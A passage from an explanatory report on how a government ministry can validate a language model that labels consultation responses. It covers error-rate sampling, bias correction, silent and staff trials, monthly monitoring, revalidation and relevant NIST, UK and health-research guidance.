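If reviewers find one serious error, the upper limit rises to about 4.7/n, so supporting a claim of "under 1%" takes about 475 outputs instead of 300. Repeated runs on the same responses don't count as independent outputs. The rule also assumes that reviewers notice every serious error. If they notice only three quarters of them, the limit when they find none rises from 3/n to 4/n.

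The overall rate of serious errors may also be the wrong measure. Suppose 50 of the 10,000 responses report a danger and the model misses all of them. Its serious error rate is only 0.5%, and a random sample of 500 responses has an 8% chance of containing none of the 50. An official who drew such a sample could correctly report a rate "under 0.6%" for a model that never detects a danger.

The ministry has to find enough danger reports to measure how many of them the model catches. It could read every response that contains words such as "injury" or "unsafe", plus a random sample of the others. If it finds 40 danger reports and the model flagged 38 of them, the model caught 95% of those, but it may do worse on reports that use less obvious words. The ministry might reasonably decide to have officials read every response for dangers and to use the model only for the total.

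### Repeating runs and rewording prompts

The ministry then runs the model on the 500 checked responses several more times and with several differently worded prompts. This takes little extra work because the correct labels already exist. The consistency and robustness measures that Rabanser and colleagues use for agents also work here.

The correction protects the total against some of this variation. Suppose a second prompt labels 46% of all responses and 45% of the sample as supportive. The uncorrected totals differ by 6 points, but the second corrected estimate is 46 − (45 − 32), which is also 33%. The individual labels remain unstable, which matters if officials use them to decide which responses to read.

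The ministry should register its models and prompts in advance and report the results from all of them, as Baumann and colleagues advise, so that no one can pick the prompt that gives the most convenient answer. They also found that choosing the best of 18 models on a hand-labelled sample reduced wrong conclusions by about 4 percentage points, compared with always using GPT-4o. The ministry should make this choice with its pilot sample and keep the 500 for the final test, because if it tried 20 prompts on the 500 and reported the accuracy of the best one, some of that accuracy would be due to luck.

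If the ministry wants only the total for this one consultation, it can publish 33% without further studies, along with the margin of error and the range from the disputed labels. The hand-checked sample already measures the model's error on these responses. The later studies are needed if the ministry wants to use the model routinely or let individual labels affect what officials read.

### The silent trial

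In the next consultation, the model labels responses as they arrive, but officials work as usual and don't see its output. This can reveal problems that a tidy set of past responses would not. Some people send scanned letters or attachments that the software can't open, and others reply in another language. A campaign group might send 2,000 copies of the same letter, and the model could mislabel them all.

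Officials later label a random sample of 300 live responses without seeing the model's labels. The sample has to include responses the model didn't flag, because checking only the flagged ones would reveal false alarms but no missed cases. The ministry should also count every response the model failed to process. If 5% of files don't open and the ministry excludes them, the measured accuracy will apply only to the other 95%.

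The ministry stops if the model's accuracy is below the ministry's limit, or if so many files need manual handling that the model saves no time. The trial should take place before staff depend on the tool. Hospitals already depended on Epic's sepsis alerts when the alerts were tested.

### Testing with staff

A silent trial can't show whether officials will correct the model's mistakes or copy them. To find out, the ministry can compare officials who use the model with officials who follow current practice, and assess the final labels instead of the model's suggestions.

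Suppose officials mislabel 10% of responses now and the ministry hopes to cut that to 8%. A test would need about 3,200 labels in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that improvement, and more if officials differ widely in skill. Thirteen officials could produce these labels if each labeled the 500 responses that already have agreed labels and saw the model's suggestions for a random half. This would take each official about 17 hours. The officials who created the agreed labels shouldn't take part.

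The ministry can also use the model's errors in the 500 responses to measure how well officials check the model's labels. If the model mislabels 75 responses and officials correct only 20 of those when they see its suggestion, the ministry can't count on human review to remove most errors. It could also test showing the suggestion only after the official has chosen a label.

In work that affects people more directly, validation studies should measure outcomes further from the model's output. In the Kenyan trial, for example, Agweyu and colleagues randomly assigned the tool to clinicians and then followed their patients' health. Such trials can become expensive. Simulations after this one indicated that detecting modest differences in hospitalisations and deaths would take more than 100,000 patients, and the researchers decided not to extend it.

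Mondal and Bhardwaj would add a later test in which users work without the model. After six months with a tool, people may perform well with it but do the work less well unaided than they did before. This matters to a ministry that expects officials to check the model's work or take over when it fails.

### Releasing in stages and revalidating

A team that passes these tests can start using the model while other teams continue as before. Each month, two officials label 100 random responses without seeing the model's output. If the model is normally wrong 15% of the time, the ministry could investigate whenever it finds 23 or more errors. This would cause a false alarm in about 2% of months. If the true error rate rose to 25%, the check would detect the increase within one month about 70% of the time and within two months about 90% of the time.

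An alarm is useful only if someone has the authority to switch off the model. Fourie and colleagues recommend naming a person responsible for each decision the model contributes to, and keeping the ability to do the work without the model. The ministry would therefore need enough trained staff to label a consultation by hand, or it would have to accept a delay.

A new model, prompt or kind of consultation requires revalidation. The ministry can run the old and new versions on its 500 checked responses and look only at the labels that changed. If the new version corrects 20 labels and introduces 10 errors, its accuracy is 2 percentage points higher, with a margin of error of about 2 points. Officials should read all 30 responses whose labels changed, because the new errors might include a missed danger.

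The saved responses become less useful as topics change and staff adjust prompts to fit them, so the ministry adds 200 fresh ones at each revalidation. It should also keep the saved set private to avoid contamination. NIST, the US standards institute, has a programme that also tests models on hidden data, but it is starting with image analysis (Bordoloi, 2026, *NIST Launches AI Evaluation Program With Secure Testbed for Model Assessment*).

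The ministry can't reuse the 7-point correction for another model or consultation, so it needs a new random sample for each new total. If a new model overstates support by only 1 point and the ministry still subtracts 7, its estimate will be 6 points too low.

### What low-stakes uses can skip

Someone who uses a model to suggest titles for a talk needs none of these studies, because a bad suggestion does no harm. An archive that uses a model to label documents by subject needs to test it on a sample of its own documents and check it occasionally, but probably doesn't need a silent trial or a test with staff.

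Validation can require fewer steps when a model's outputs are easy to check. A physicist who tests every result against a known formula doesn't need to measure the model's error rate, provided the test would expose the errors that matter. A researcher who reads every abstract that a model flags doesn't need to measure false alarms carefully, but still needs to read a random sample of the rejected abstracts to find out what the model misses.

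Someone should assess how much harm an error could do in each use. A search tool that is harmless for a reading list could be dangerous in a drug safety review, so the review team can't skip the local test even if the software is the same.

### What official guidance covers

The ministry can find plenty of guidance on measuring models, but much of it is new or still in draft. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced a public draft in January 2026, with comments due by the end of March. The draft covers choosing benchmarks, running them and reporting the results. NIST acknowledges that benchmarks can't meet every evaluation objective but considers them particularly useful when time, expertise or money is short. A response from Princeton, *NIST benchmark reliability*, calls accuracy "necessary but insufficient" and urges NIST to make reliability a main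 objective.

NIST's statistical guide, published in February 2026, helps evaluators calculate uncertainty and distinguish variation between questions from inconsistency in a model's answers to the same question. It would help the ministry interpret a benchmark score, but the score would still be based on questions from outside the ministry.

NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) is closer to what the ministry needs. This draft sets out a four-stage method for designing tests around an organisation's own goals. Its comment period ended in October. In November NIST released another draft, on measuring "uplift", or how much a system improves what people can do. Comparing staff with and without a model measures uplift. The November draft is open for comment until 22 February (NIST, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*, 2026).

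International guidance is narrower. A network of government AI institutes, whose ten members include the UK, the US, Japan, Kenya and the EU, completed its first best-practice document in July, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The document, NAAIMES (2026), explicitly excludes how to build an evaluation and how to interpret its results, which are the parts the ministry would find hardest.

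Memorandum M-25-21, which the White House budget office issued in April 2025, requires US federal agencies to test high-impact AI before using it, assess its likely impact, monitor it and provide human oversight. AI is high-impact when its output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. The memorandum gave agencies a year to comply. A model that decides who receives a benefit would clearly qualify as high-impact, but one that counts consultation responses might not, even if the count influences a rule that affects millions of people.

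The UK government's guidance on evaluating AI interventions accompanies the Magenta Book, its general manual on evaluating policy. It treats an AI tool like any other intervention, to be evaluated by comparing what happened with what would have happened without it. This supports the test with staff more than it supports the earlier accuracy checks.

Health researchers have checklists for reporting their studies. TRIPOD-LLM, from 2025, covers studies that develop or evaluate language models in healthcare, and lists details to report, such as the model version and prompts. DECIDE-AI, from 2022, covers the first small studies of AI decision support with real patients, including how clinicians used the system. Under RAISE, which Cochrane and other evidence-synthesis organisations support, reviewers who use AI in systematic reviews remain responsible for the result and have to justify that use.

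A well-reported study can still show that a model is unfit for use. These checklists don't set an acceptable error rate, and couldn't sensibly set one for every task, so the ministry has to choose its own limit, here 4 points, and justify it to the people whose responses it is counting.

### When models change faster than trials finish

One objection to long trials is that the model may be obsolete by the time the results appear. A hospital that insisted on a completed trial of the latest model would never adopt a model. The Kenyan trial enrolled its first patient in April 2025, and Agweyu and colleagues published the results in June 2026. By then, developers had released much stronger models than GPT-4o.

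This objection is weaker for the quicker studies. The ministry can label a fresh sample in a week, and its test with staff would take each official about 17 hours. A long trial is necessary mainly when the outcome is rare or slow to appear.

Some of a trial's findings can also remain useful after the model it tested is replaced. Clinicians in Kenya fully followed the tool's advice after only about a fifth of the red alerts that physicians reviewed. A model with better medical knowledge would not necessarily change that, so the trial still gives a clinic planning to introduce a newer model reason to work on how staff respond to alerts.

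An organisation can connect a trial of an old model to a new one by comparing both models on the same saved cases. If the new model makes fewer errors in every important group of cases, and staff see its output in the same form, the old trial is reasonable evidence that the new model will do no worse. The main risk is that people check a better model less, which could cancel the gain. Monthly checks of the final work, after officials have reviewed it, would show whether that is happening.

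Updates also make it easy to run a new trial. When a new version arrives, the ministry can give it to a randomly chosen half of its teams for the first month while the others keep the old one. The ministry then learns whether the update improves the finished work, and no team has to work without a model. But to find out whether either version is better than no model, some teams would have to work without one.
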